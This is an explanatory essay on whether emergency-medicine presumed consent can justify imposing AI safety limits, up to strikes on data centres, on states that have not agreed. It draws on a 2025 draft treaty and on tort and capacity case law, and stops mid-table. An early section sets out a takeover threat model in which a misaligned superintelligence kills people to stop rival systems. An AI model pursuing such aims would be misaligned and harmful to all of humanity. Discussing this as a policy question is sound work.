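# Presumed consent in medical emergencies as a model for imposing AI safety rules on countries that have not agreed

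## What is the argument from the unconscious patient to imposed AI rules?

In emergency medicine, presumed consent is the assumption that a patient who cannot speak would agree to urgent treatment. The usual example is a patient who arrives at a hospital unconscious and will die without a blood transfusion. The doctors may give the blood without asking the patient. The legal rule that allows this, the emergency doctrine, applies when the patient cannot decide, delay would do serious harm, and the doctors have no reason to believe that the patient would refuse.

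Some people who fear a catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI) want limits on its development that apply to every country, including those that have never agreed to them. These limits conflict with the basic rule of international law that states choose their own obligations. Medicine also treats consent as basic, but it allows doctors to treat an unconscious patient without consent in an emergency. The argument is that a country that has not accepted the limits resembles this patient, so those who see the danger may act before it has agreed.

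### AI catastrophe and the reach of a single project

An AI catastrophe here means harm from AI on the scale of mass death, permanent loss of human control or human extinction. The fear centres on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability across almost all intellectual tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) summarises the reasoning behind this fear. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation in California that has long warned of extinction from AI.

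Developers create an AI system through an automated training process that adjusts billions or trillions of numbers, rather than by writing its behaviour line by line. No one can tell what the system's aims are from those numbers or set them by hand. A sufficiently capable system with the wrong aims might kill people to stop them from building competitors to it, or as a side effect of pursuing something else. Scher and colleagues distinguish this danger from AI-assisted wars, economic upheaval and police-state surveillance, which they think humanity could probably survive.

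The evidence for the danger is mostly expert opinion. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, in which 38 percent of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) relies on a 2023 public statement that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and stresses that many of the expert signatories are independent of the industry. These opinions are a reason to take the danger seriously, but a doctor has stronger evidence, because the doctor can see the bleeding and knows how such patients usually fare.

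Unsafe coal mines mostly kill miners in the country that runs them, but a superintelligence able to overpower humanity would endanger every country, wherever its data centre stood. Cautious countries would not reduce this danger much by pausing only their own projects. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. They estimated that a joint American and Chinese pause, without enforcement elsewhere, would probably last a couple of years before the next developer caught up, and concluded that a halt has to cover every country.

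### Why consent stands in the way

International law gives no country a general power to legislate for another. In *Disconsents*, a study of modern law's reliance on consent, Levinson and Pozen (2026) note that most international law presupposes the consent of sovereign states. Under Article 34 of the 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a state that is not party to it without that state's consent. *1986 Vienna Convention. Article 34* (2025), a commentary on the parallel rule for treaties with international organisations, calls this a fundamental principle of international law.

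The Convention leaves a few slow ways around the rule. A state can accept an obligation under a treaty it has not joined. A treaty rule can also come to bind outside states as international custom, but this usually requires wide and settled practice, which does not exist for limits on AI. Article 52 makes a treaty void if a state concluded it under a threat or use of force that violates the principles of the United Nations Charter, but it does not mention economic pressure.

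An imposed rule is a restriction on AI development that other states enforce against a state which has not accepted it. The means range from trade restrictions, sanctions and visa bans to cyberattacks, the seizure of computer chips and air strikes on data centres, and some need much more justification than others. A government that stops its own companies from selling chips abroad is mostly deciding about its own trade, and Article 34 is little obstacle to that. Bombing a data centre in another country, however, would ordinarily be an act of war. The comparison with medicine matters most for the forceful measures, because doing something to another person's body, such as giving a transfusion, would also be wrong without some special reason.

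### The draft agreement of November 2025

Scher and colleagues drafted the most detailed public example of such rules. Its fifteen articles, with notes, are meant to illustrate what governments might sign if they became as alarmed as the drafters, who concede that the political will for it does not yet exist.

Each party would promise not to develop superintelligence and to prevent anyone on its territory from doing so. The draft defines superintelligence as any AI with enough superhuman ability to "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody can predict which training run would produce such a system, so the working limits apply to the amount of computation used in training. Inspectors can measure this in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are individual arithmetic steps.

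| Size of a new training run | What the draft requires |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited, apart from specific exemptions |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approved methods only, and written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or oversight |

The ceiling was low even when it was set. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Parties would also have 120 days to move every cluster of chips more powerful than sixteen Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into declared and monitored facilities. They would open chip factories to monitoring and ban research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. Existing chatbots could keep running, and the draft encourages narrow uses such as medical diagnosis.

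Even the members consent to the rules only in a limited sense. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, decides by consensus and can amend the agreement for everyone. After a smaller country consented to join, the two powers could change its obligations without its vote. The country could withdraw on twelve months' notice, but during that year it would have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment.

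Countries that never join face stricter rules. Parties may not sell them AI chips, or the machines used to make those chips, without special authorisation, which is refused by default. Other advanced chips need authorisation too, and the draft's definition of "advanced" includes an older manufacturing generation common in ordinary electronics, so the restriction could affect much more than AI. Countries outside the agreement could still rent monitored chips over the internet, though cutting off that access is mentioned as a possible further step. Each party must assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures to prevent these countries from developing superintelligence.

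Article XII of the draft, on "Protective Actions", permits the use of force. Any party may take necessary and proportionate action if there is credible evidence that a state or other actor, whether or not it is a party, is working towards superintelligence in breach of the agreement's limits or imminently intends to. Permitted measures include cyber operations to sabotage AI development, the seizure of chip clusters and military action to destroy AI hardware. Parties may still act against a country that has withdrawn. Article II broadens these powers by presuming that unauthorised AI development beyond the limits is aimed at superintelligence. Together, the two articles would let a party treat a training run the size of DeepSeek-V3's as an attempt to build superintelligence, even in a country that had never signed the agreement.

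The article does contain safeguards:

- Protective Actions are a last resort. Except in emergencies, sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council come first.
- The acting party must limit harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements", and may not use the action to annex territory, change a regime or take resources.
- It must publish a statement that explains the purpose, names the targets and gives the conditions under which it will stop, and it must stop once the threat has ended.
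- The Executive Council reviews every action and can respond with measures such as sanctions if it finds the action unnecessary, disproportionate or badly aimed.

These limits protect a country outside the agreement less than one inside it. The Council does not have to review an action before it happens, and only parties can open a dispute about misuse. The Council also acts by consensus, so the United States or China could apparently block a finding against itself. In Article XII, the parties agree that a proper Protective Action is not an act of aggression. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, that promise cannot bind a country outside the agreement whose data centre they have destroyed, so that country can still call the action an attack.

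In their notes on Article XII, Scher and colleagues explain that force has to be available because deterrence must hold even towards actors who "wrongly perceive" a recklessly built superintelligence as beneficial. They expect other countries to join once those countries understand the risks better, but Article XII applies even before they do. Its stated legal basis is self-defence. They never compare an unwilling country with a patient or claim that it has in some sense consented.

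### Medical comparisons already in print

People have compared governing to doctoring since at least Plato. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* quotes his attack on democracy in the *Republic*, where the sick man must go to the physician and whoever wants to be governed must go to "him who is able to govern". Unlike the unconscious patient, Plato's sick man is awake and goes to the doctor himself.

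For superintelligence, the closest comparison comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and it points the other way. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, likens humanity to a patient with advanced heart disease who must choose between a dangerous operation and a slower death without it. The operation is building superintelligence. The disease is ordinary mortality, which kills some 170,000 people a day and which a well-behaved superintelligence might largely cure. In his simplest model people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it, if all goes well. If *x* is the probability that it kills everyone at once, then building it raises life expectancy whenever

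(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

that is, whenever *x* is below about 97 percent. The result depends heavily on the assumed gain. If success brought only 60 years in place of 40, the same sum would put the limit at about 33 percent. Bostrom's fuller models, which allow for safety research, often favour a delay, though usually one of less than ten years.

Bostrom's calculation counts only the life-years of people now alive and leaves out future generations. The statistician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the conclusion accelerationist and points out that Bostrom reaches it even though he considers extinction a serious possibility. Another objection concerns consent. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a critic, apparently the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit, complained that the analysis leaves out the patient's preferences and lets "a utilitarian social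 planner" decide when to operate. People may want their children to have happy lives, or want to live in a world they understand, and a sum of life-years includes neither preference. Bostrom does describe a patient who is conscious and deciding for himself, so the surgery comparison does not by itself give anyone permission to operate. But a government that rejects a halt could use the comparison to defend its decision. Scher and colleagues call a 10 percent chance of extinction unacceptable, while Bostrom would accept a far higher chance on some assumptions, largely because they count different things.

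Two further pieces use the idea of consent without applying it to states. TDWI's *Should AI Require Societal Informed Consent* (2023), an article from a data-industry publisher, holds that society "certainly does not consent" to doomsday scenarios and that government should try to prevent them. In this article, the developers are the ones acting without permission. That is awkward for any country that wants to cast itself as the patient, because a state that builds superintelligence looks to everyone else like a surgeon operating on people who never agreed. *When Exceptions are the Norm* (2019), a paper on robots that touch people, is closer to the emergency case. It uses the narrower sense of presumed consent in American tort law, where someone knows that another person has not consented but reasonably believes that the person would if asked. In one of its examples, a bystander who breaks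 a child's arm while pushing the child out of the path of traffic is not liable.

A search found no published argument that uses the unconscious patient to justify imposing rules on states, so the version below is a reconstruction. It should not be attributed to Scher and colleagues or to Bostrom.

### The argument in premises

1. A doctor may treat a patient who has not consented if the patient cannot decide, delay would do serious harm, and the doctor has no reason to believe that the patient would refuse.
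2. Those three conditions would justify acting without consent on a state, just as they do on a person.
3. A state that has not accepted a given rule against AI catastrophe is, where this danger is concerned, unable to decide.
4. Waiting until the state can decide would mean a serious risk of AI catastrophe, which imposing the rule now would reduce.
5. Other states have no reason to believe that this state would refuse the rule if it were able to decide.
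6. Therefore other states may impose the rule on it without its consent.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. The argument also has an advantage over an appeal to self-defence, which treats the target as a danger to be stopped, whereas the doctor in premise 1 tries to do what the patient would want. A defender of imposed rules could say that the people of the unwilling country would likewise want a halt on superintelligence, since they would die in the catastrophe along with everyone else and would presumably prefer to live. If so, imposing the rule does not override their will and may even serve it.

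Premise 2 assumes a good deal. A patient is one person, but a state's government and population may want different things, so anyone making the argument has to settle whose inability to consent and whose likely refusal count. The states imposing the rules also differ from a doctor, who owes patients a duty of care and does not normally compete with them. Under the draft agreement, the two countries that lead in AI would have the most power over everyone else's AI.

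Premises 3 and 5 fit the draft badly. A country that "wrongly perceives" superintelligence as beneficial holds a false belief about it, and a person with a false belief has usually made a decision, even if a bad one. Article XII also covers countries that have formally withdrawn, and the coalition would have a record of their objection. The medical argument works best for a country that has taken no position, but the draft reserves its harshest measures for countries that go ahead regardless.

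A defender who has to give up premise 3 or premise 5 could still argue that the country would have agreed had it been informed and rational, or that its people would agree even though its government does not. The defender could also drop the appeal to consent and rest the case on the danger to everyone else, which is much closer to what Scher and colleagues argue.

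## When may a doctor treat a patient who has not consented?

The argument's first premise gives three conditions for treating a patient without consent. They are a fair summary of the law, but courts also limit what the doctor may do and for how long, and specify whom the doctor must try to ask first. Lawyers also disagree about why the exception exists, which affects how far anyone can extend it beyond hospitals.

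In common-law countries such as England, Canada and the United States, treating an adult without consent is normally battery, a civil wrong for which the patient can sue even if the treatment worked. Judge Benjamin Cardozo stated the rule and its exception in a 1914 New York case, *Schloendorff v. Society of New York Hospital*. He wrote that a surgeon who operates without consent commits an assault "except in cases of emergency, where the patient is unconscious" and the operation cannot wait (text reproduced by the LSU Law Center).

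### The test in the Restatement (Second)

American judges developed most of this law case by case, and it varies between states. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practising lawyers and academics, summarises such law in volumes called Restatements. Restatements do not bind courts, but courts often follow them. By 2021 American courts had cited the Institute's work on torts (civil wrongs) more than 88,000 times, according to the Institute's press release *Restatement Third of Torts* (2021).

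Section 892D of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, which the Institute published in 1979, deals with emergencies. Someone who acts on another person without consent is not liable if:

- (a) an emergency makes it necessary, or apparently necessary, to act to prevent harm to that person before there is an opportunity to obtain consent from them or from someone empowered to consent for them; and
- (b) the one who acts has no reason to believe that the person, given the opportunity, would decline.

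The word "opportunity" in this test accounts for patients who are unable to decide, since a doctor has no opportunity to ask someone who is unconscious. In *Shine v. Vega* (1999), a doctor had put a breathing tube into the windpipe of a woman with severe asthma over her objections. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court held that a doctor may presume consent only when the patient is unconscious or otherwise incapable of giving it. A conscious patient may be incapable, for example, because she cannot understand and weigh the relevant information, but mortal danger alone does not allow a doctor to presume consent.

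The harm must also be imminent and serious. The Massachusetts court relied on *Canterbury v. Spence*, a leading 1972 federal decision, under which the harm from not treating must be imminent and outweigh any harm the treatment threatens. States differ on how serious the harm must be. The strictest require a danger to life or limb, according to the LSU Law Center's *The Emergency Exception*, and many others include serious permanent injury. *Does Saying “Yes” Always Make It Right?* (Geisinger, 2021) cites a Louisiana case in which the court refused to count a "precautionary measure" as an emergency because it was not immediately needed. Rules against AI catastrophe are also precautionary, so anyone who defends imposing them must show more than that they are prudent.

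A doctor who reasonably believes there is an emergency may treat a patient without consent, even if it turns out there was no emergency. Section 892D allows for this with the words "apparently necessary". The LSU Law Center gives the example of a neighbour who brings a sick child to a hospital while the parents are unreachable. The doctor cannot tell how ill the child is without starting tests and treatment. If the hospital treats the child and there was no emergency, the parents could sue, but most juries would be unwilling to award damages for good care given in good faith. If the hospital refuses and the child dies, it has to explain to a jury why a technicality about consent stopped it from helping.

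An advocate of imposed AI rules can fairly use this example to argue that nobody has to prove a catastrophe is certain before acting, and that a mistaken rescue may be easier to excuse than a fatal delay. But the jury in the example forgives a hospital for care that was beneficial, or at least competent, and a mistaken air strike on a data centre would be much harder to forgive.

Clause (b) requires only that the doctor have no reason to expect the patient to refuse. The doctor does not need evidence that the patient would agree, which is usually unavailable when the patient is a stranger in an ambulance. This makes the condition easy to meet, but a signed refusal card in the patient's wallet may be enough to defeat it.

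### Four categories in the Restatement (Third)

The Institute began revising this part of the law in 2012, and the law professor Kenneth Simons led the drafting. Section 12 of the revision lists four categories of consent, any one of which prevents liability. The 2019 draft of it appears in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Torts*. Simons, in *Actual, apparent and hypothetical consent in tort law*, illustrates them:

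- Actual consent is willingness. A patient who comes for an annual check-up is willing to have the usual examination, even if she never says so.
- Apparent consent exists when someone reasonably believes that the other person is willing, whether or not this is true. A ship's passenger tells a friend that she does not want a vaccination, then stands in the queue and holds out her arm to the nurse.
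- Presumed consent, in the Restatement's narrow sense, covers someone who knows that the other person has not consented, but who has a good justification for going ahead and no reason to expect an objection. A camper puts a sleeping bag over a companion who has fallen asleep and is shivering.
- The emergency doctrine covers urgent action to protect life or health. Police officers who believe that a man is threatening his wife with a gun carry her to their car, because she is too drunk to understand what they are telling her.

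Commentators quote different drafts. Simons's paper uses a 2017 draft, in which the emergency doctrine was § 18. Section 17 of that draft covered "implied-in-law" consent, which excused certain trivial contacts even when the other person objected. In his example, a man boards a crowded bus and shouts that nobody may touch him, and another passenger brushes past him anyway. By 2019 the drafters had dropped this category and moved the emergency doctrine to § 17. They explained that if an act should be lawful despite an objection, it is better for a court to name the real defence, such as necessity or self-defence, than to pretend that the person agreed. Simons takes the same view in a later article (abstract on LexBlog, 2026).

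This makes it hard to describe rules imposed on an objecting state as consensual. The drafters stopped using the word "consent" even for contact as minor as a brush on a bus once the passenger had objected, so the word is unlikely to cover closing a data centre by force over a state's objection.

According to the American Law Institute, its members approved §§ 12 to 16 at their 2019 meeting but ran out of time before reaching § 17. They approved a later draft of § 17 in 2021. Geisinger describes the 2019 draft of § 17, which the members never voted on. The official volume is now the authority for exact wording. The Institute announced its publication in April in *Intentional Torts to Persons Is Now Available* (2026).

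The 2017 and 2019 drafts agree in substance on the emergency doctrine. The person who acts must reasonably believe that there is a risk to the other's life or health, that this risk outweighs the intrusion, and that there is no time to obtain consent. There must also be no reason to believe that the other would have refused. This is somewhat stricter than § 892D, which covers harm in general and does not expressly weigh risk against intrusion. The wording on presumed consent in § 16 changed more. In the 2017 draft, the person acting only had to be "justified" in going ahead without actual consent. In the 2019 draft, which the members approved subject to editing, the justification had to come from "prevailing social norms". Simons's 2026 abstract still includes the condition that there be no reason to expect a refusal, for both presumed consent and the emergency doctrine.

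### Why presumed consent in § 16 is a different rule

Presumed consent in the Restatement's sense can apply where there is no danger. In one of Simons's examples, a woman in a cinema taps a stranger on the shoulder to ask her to turn off her phone, and the tap aggravates an old injury. The woman is not liable, although she acted for her own benefit and did not ask first, because people customarily accept a tap on the shoulder and she had no reason to think this stranger would object. The justification under § 16 is custom rather than danger, and custom generally permits only small intrusions. A surgeon who amputates a leg without consent must rely instead on the emergency doctrine, which applies only if the patient's life or health is at stake and there is no time to ask.

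Simons calls the emergency doctrine an unusually compelling instance of presumed consent, and in *The Role of Tort Theory in the Third Restatement of Torts* (2024) he describes presumed consent as a generalisation of the principles behind that doctrine. Presumed consent has weaker support than the emergency doctrine. Courts have long accepted the emergency doctrine, but Geisinger reports a debate over whether presumed consent in § 16 reflects existing law.

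§ 16 allows action without an emergency and § 17 allows drastic action, but neither allows drastic action without an emergency, so the two can't be combined to justify imposing drastic AI rules when there is none. The 2019 comments on § 16 also warn against relying on a "generally reliable predictive judgment" about what people want. A doctor who could easily ask a patient may not skip the question because most patients say yes. Similarly, a coalition would still have to ask a country that had not yet answered, even if other countries widely accepted the AI rule.

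### Would the patient have agreed, or was the treatment necessary?

One explanation of the emergency doctrine is that the patient would have agreed. According to the LSU Law Center, courts assume that an unconscious patient would consent if able to, because a reasonable person would want medical care in an emergency. The philosopher Joel Feinberg, whom Simons quotes, called this "dispositional consent." He held that it applies only when the evidence that the person would agree is overwhelmingly strong, there is no chance to ask in time, and the action would prevent a serious loss rather than merely bring a benefit. Because this explanation depends on what the patient would have chosen, evidence about patients' actual wishes can show that the courts' assumption is wrong.

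Lord Goff gave a different explanation in *Re F* (1989), a case in the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court. Doctors proposed to sterilise a 36-year-old woman whose mental disability left her unable to consent. Lord Goff found no English authority on whether doctors could treat such a patient at all, so he looked for a principle that would permit it. He did not want to rely on implied consent. Some judges had explained why jostling in a crowd is lawful by supposing that everyone who goes out has agreed to it. He thought this artificial, particularly for people who cannot agree because of their youth or mental disorder.

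He relied instead on necessity, which judges had recognised in three kinds of case. The first was destroying a house to stop a fire from spreading, as in the Great Fire of London in 1666. The second was entering a neighbour's land to save one's own property. The third was helping someone who had not consented, for example by dragging a man out of the path of a vehicle. Medical treatment belongs to the third kind, in which the person whose rights are overridden is also the person who benefits.

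Lord Goff set two requirements for such help. There must be a necessity to act when it is not practicable to communicate with the person being helped, and the action must be one that a reasonable person would take in the best interests of the person being helped. An emergency often creates the necessity, but an emergency is not required. He traced the principle to Roman law, which let someone manage the affairs of an owner who was away for a long time, and to the old rule that a ship's master in a distant port could act for an owner he could not consult. He added that modern communications have overcome the master's difficulty. Governments are also easy to reach, so a coalition imposing AI safety rules on them could not claim that it had no way to ask for their consent.

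He also ruled out what he called officious intervention. Nobody may step in when a more appropriate person is available and willing to act, or against the known wishes of the person concerned, "to the extent that he is capable of rationally forming such a wish". American courts, at least, let competent patients refuse treatment for reasons that doctors think unwise, as the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court emphasised, so the word "rationally" may not help a defender of imposed rules who thinks a country's refusal unwise.

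Only one of the two explanations gives an answer in F's own case. She had been severely disabled since infancy. Asking whether she would have agreed to sterilisation means imagining an F without the disability, who would have led a different life and might have wanted children. Nothing about the real F shows what that woman would have chosen, so the idea that the patient would have agreed gives no answer. Best interests does, because the judges could compare the operation with the likely effects of a pregnancy on F as she was. They held that the doctors could lawfully operate. Section 892D would not have covered the operation, because it was not urgent.

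The necessity explanation covers more cases, but it gives more power to whoever judges the patient's interests. Lord Griffiths, who sat in the same case, thought it unsatisfactory to leave so grave a decision to the people caring for F, and he would have made sterilisation without a court's approval unlawful. His colleagues did not think that judges could make such a rule. The draft AI agreement of 2025 has a similar gap, since its Executive Council need not review a Protective Action until after it has been taken.

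English courts later extended the doctrine of necessity. In an unrelated case in 2000, the Court of Appeal held that the need to protect an incapacitated woman could override her perceived wishes and even justify restraining or detaining her (*Re F (Adult Patient)*, summarised by CASCAIDr, 2017). The Mental Capacity Act 2005 has since replaced most of these rules in England and Wales. It keeps best interests as the standard but requires the decision-maker to consider the person's past and present wishes, which brings the two explanations closer together.

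The choice between these two explanations affects how a coalition could justify imposing AI rules. To claim that the people of an unwilling country would want a halt, it would need the first explanation and evidence about those people. Under the second, it could judge the country's interests for itself, but it would have to act for that country's sake and could not claim to be carrying out anyone's will. If its main purpose were to protect everyone else, imposing the rules would be more like destroying a house to stop the Great Fire than like treating a patient.

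### Limits on the doctor's power

Even in a true emergency, a doctor may treat only what cannot wait. Lord Goff wrote that when an accident has left a patient temporarily unconscious, a surgeon should do no more than the patient's interests reasonably require before the patient wakes up. Cases are harder when a surgeon discovers something unexpected during an operation. Lord Goff mentioned two Canadian examples but left open what the surgeon may do.

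In *Marshall v. Curry* (1933), a surgeon in Nova Scotia was repairing a man's hernia when he found a diseased testicle and removed it. The patient sued and lost, because the court accepted that the testicle threatened his health and possibly his life, and that putting off the removal would have been unreasonable. The judge relied on the surgeon's duty to save life and health rather than inventing a consent for the patient. Lord Goff later relied on necessity in much the same way. In *Murray v. McMurchy* (1949), a doctor in British Columbia was performing a caesarean section when he found fibroid tumours in the wall of the womb. He tied the woman's fallopian tubes to spare her the dangers of another pregnancy. She sued and won. Doing both procedures at once was convenient, but the tumours posed no immediate danger and she could have decided for herself after waking up.

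The doctor in *Murray* may well have been right about the danger of another pregnancy, but he lost because the danger was far enough off for the patient to decide for herself. By the same reasoning, stopping a particular AI training run that is about to produce something dangerous is easier to defend than permanently capping everyone's computing.

Doctors also cannot use the emergency exception as a substitute for a lasting arrangement. The LSU Law Center says the major abuse of the exception is using it to treat chronically ill patients who are incompetent to consent. Such patients should have a legal guardian, and the exception does not cover their routine care. English law was more permissive. Lord Goff allowed the carers of someone with a permanent incapacity to provide ordinary dental treatment, dress the person and put them to bed without anyone's consent.

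If the patient cannot decide, American doctors must try to ask a relative when there is time, and the emergency exception does not cover a doctor who has time but prefers not to ask. Section 892D includes this requirement by referring to a person "empowered to consent", and *Canterbury* requires doctors to try to get a relative's consent if possible. In *Shine*, the patient's sister was at the hospital and her father had been on the phone from England, but nobody asked either of them to consent to the breathing tube. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court ordered a new trial, in part because the jury had not been able to decide whether the staff could have obtained a relative's consent.

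The doctor's power to treat without consent lasts only while the patient is unable to decide. Once the patient is awake and can think clearly, the doctor must let them decide about any further treatment, and may not continue just because the treatment seemed reasonable earlier. This applies even if the patient's life is still in danger and the doctor believes their choice will be fatal.

The doctor may later have to prove that the exception applied. The Massachusetts court placed this burden on the doctor and the hospital, citing the reasoning in *Canterbury* that whoever relies on an exception should prove it applies, and is also more likely to have the facts. Other courts may disagree. Geisinger notes that the 2019 draft of the Restatement took no position on the burden of proof for any of its four categories. Fewer than half of American courts have considered who must prove consent or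 its absence in a battery case, and most of those have required the patient to prove there was no consent. English courts usually do the same, while Canadian courts require the defendant to prove consent.

With an imposed AI rule, however, nobody would dispute that consent was missing. *Shine* is the closest comparison because the hospital conceded that the patient had never agreed, and the dispute was about the emergency. By that standard, the states imposing the rule would have to prove to someone other than themselves that there was an emergency.

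The comparison between a state and an emergency patient therefore has to deal with eight conditions and limits:

| Condition or limit | What it means for the doctor |
|---|---|
| Incapacity | The patient is unconscious or otherwise unable to decide. |
| Urgency | Serious harm would come before anyone could obtain consent. |
| Proportion | The harm from waiting outweighs the harm from treatment. |
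| No sign of refusal | The doctor has no reason to believe that the patient would refuse. |
| Consultation | The doctor asks an available relative or other authorised person if time allows. |
| Scope | The doctor treats only what cannot wait. |
| Duration | The power ends when the patient can decide. |
| Proof | The doctor may have to show afterwards that the exception applied. |

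## Can a country that disputes the danger be treated as unable to decide?

The emergency doctrine covers only patients who cannot decide. Premise 3 of the argument treats a country that has not accepted an AI rule as similarly unable to decide, at least about AI catastrophe. But a government that has published its reasons for rejecting the rule has plainly decided something. It is most like a patient who is awake, talks to the doctors and does not believe them. Courts have ruled on when doctors may override such patients, and they have usually been reluctant to allow it.

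### The legal test of capacity

Decision-making capacity is the ability to understand, retain and weigh the relevant information and to communicate a choice. In England and Wales, section 3 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* turns this into a test with four parts. A person is unable to make a decision if they cannot do any one of these things:

- understand the relevant information, including the foreseeable consequences of deciding either way or of not deciding;
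- retain the information, if only for a short period;
- use or weigh it in making the decision;
- communicate the decision by any means, even by blinking.

Under section 2, failing one part shows incapacity only if the failure results from an impairment of the mind or brain or a disturbance in how it functions. Anyone who alleges incapacity must show that the person more likely than not lacks capacity.

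Section 1 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* presumes that a person has capacity unless shown otherwise. Others must take all practicable steps to help a person decide before concluding that the person cannot. They also may not treat someone as unable to decide "merely because he makes an unwise decision". Refusing a life-saving operation for a poor reason may be a terrible mistake, but it does not prove that the patient lacks capacity.

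Governments have no brain, so the test applies to them only by analogy. The closest equivalent of a brain impairment would be a breakdown in the institutions a government uses to gather evidence and make decisions. Section 2 is still useful because, under it, anyone who calls a government unable to decide must identify a cause of that inability other than the decision they dislike.

### Patients who reject the diagnosis

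A leading case on patients who dispute their diagnosis is the Supreme Court of Canada's *Starson v. Swayze* (2003). Scott Starson had bipolar disorder and had published physics papers without any formal training. He was in an Ontario psychiatric hospital after being found not criminally responsible for making death threats. He accepted that he had mental problems but denied that they were an illness. His psychiatrists proposed several drugs, which he refused because earlier ones had dulled his thinking and stopped his work. He said that being made normal would be "worse than death".

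A provincial board agreed with the psychiatrists that Starson was incapable of deciding. Six of the nine judges held that this finding was unreasonable. Ontario law requires a patient to be able to understand the relevant information and to appreciate the foreseeable consequences of a decision. The majority held that a patient does not have to agree with the diagnosis or weigh the risks as the doctor does, but must be able to recognise that he may have the condition. If he fails to appreciate some consequence, the board has to find out why, since the doctors may never have explained it. Nobody at the hearing had asked Starson whether he understood that he might get worse. The majority thought the board had decided whether he was capable based on its view of what was good for him.

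Chief Justice McLachlin, writing for the three dissenters, thought the board had ample evidence for its finding. Both doctors expected Starson to deteriorate without treatment, and he had dismissed the prospect of a longer detention as a "hypothetical situation that will not occur". She considered him highly intelligent but thought his delusions prevented him from applying the information to himself. This dissent is more useful to a defender of imposed AI rules than the majority opinion is. A government that calls an AI catastrophe impossible, whatever evidence anyone offers, somewhat resembles Starson as the dissent describes him, while one that accepts the possibility but thinks it remote is more like the Starson the majority describes.

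Later events also help the defender. Solomon, O'Reilly and colleagues report in *Treatment Delayed* that by 2005 Starson had spent nearly seven years in detention without treatment. He had come to believe that someone would torture his imaginary son if he ate or drank too much, and he was close to kidney failure. The board found him incapable, his substitute decision-maker consented to treatment, and he improved dramatically on the drugs he had fought to avoid.

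Deferring to Starson nearly killed him, and after an AI catastrophe there might be nobody left to reassess. But he was found incapable in 2005 because a new delusion was stopping him from eating, which does not show that he had been incapable seven years earlier. His case does show that respecting a capable person's decision can lead to severe harm. That is an argument for changing the law on refusals, as Solomon and colleagues propose for psychiatric patients, rather than for calling every dangerous refusal incapacity.

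The English Court of Appeal went further in 2024, in a case that Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Belief and mental capacity* reproduces at length. Sudiksha Thirumalesh, who was 19 and dying of a rare genetic disease, was fully conscious but refused to believe that death was near. She wanted to try an experimental treatment abroad and to "die trying to live". Two psychiatrists had concluded that she had capacity, but a judge ruled that she could not weigh the medical information because she did not believe it.

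The Court of Appeal set the ruling aside after her death. The hospital had at first argued that a patient must believe information on which there is an "objectively verifiable medical consensus". By the end of the hearing it accepted that disbelief may indicate incapacity but does not establish it, and the court agreed. Lady Justice King held that the statutory test contains no separate requirement of belief. Since a patient can have capacity while rejecting a prognosis that every doctor shares, it is hard to argue that a government lacks capacity because it rejects a forecast on which specialists disagree.

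### Too drunk to refuse?

Some patients who object loudly are unable to decide. In 1987 Craig Miller arrived at a Rhode Island hospital after a car crash, with cuts to his face and the equivalent of sixteen alcoholic drinks in his blood. The doctors wanted to cut into his abdomen and wash it out to check for internal bleeding. Miller told them not to and tried to get up. Staff strapped him to a trolley, anaesthetised him and carried out the procedure. He sued, and a jury awarded him $10,100.

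In *Miller v. Rhode Island Hospital* (1993), the Supreme Court of Rhode Island ordered a new trial. It held that the trial judge was wrong to tell the jury that drunkenness does not make a person of sound mind incapable, and wrong to keep out most of the hospital's medical evidence. A jury had to decide whether Miller, the patient, was too drunk to understand his condition, the procedure and the risks of having or refusing it. The LSU Law Center's *When Does the Emergency Exception Apply?* describes the decision as approving what the hospital did, but the court left that question open.

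Like the Massachusetts court in *Shine*, the judges held that a capable patient's refusal binds the doctor even in an emergency. The hospital's standard practice was to perform the procedure without consent on accident victims whose blood alcohol was above 0.10 percent, the legal limit for drivers. The judges held that drinking does not make every patient incapable of deciding, so the hospital had to assess each patient rather than rely on a blood alcohol reading. A coalition that treated every government rejecting its rule as unable to decide would be using a cruder test than the hospital's, which at least measured something other than the refusal.

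### Ignorance, impairment and disagreement

The doctors could have measured Miller's alcohol level before asking him anything, and it would have given them the same reason to doubt his judgment if he had consented. Evidence that does not depend on the person's answer distinguishes impaired judgment from disagreement. If the only reason to question a government's competence is that it refuses the rule, its refusal shows only that it disagrees.

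The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a patient who is capable of deciding but refuses safe and beneficial surgery because he misunderstands a simple medical fact. Under current medical practice, doctors may not tie him down and operate, even if there is no time to correct him. Some philosophers disagree. Julian Savulescu has argued, in somewhat similar cases, that forcing care on such a patient frustrates a "mere desire" and not a rational one. His argument depends on what the patient would want if better informed, not on incapacity.

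Governments can also be ignorant by choice. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* accuses the political left of largely refusing to engage seriously with the technology. A ministry that did the same would know little about the danger, but its officials could begin learning about it at any time.

| Reason for the refusal | A patient | A government | What others may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Misunderstands a medical fact | Has never studied the evidence | Explain, and ask again |
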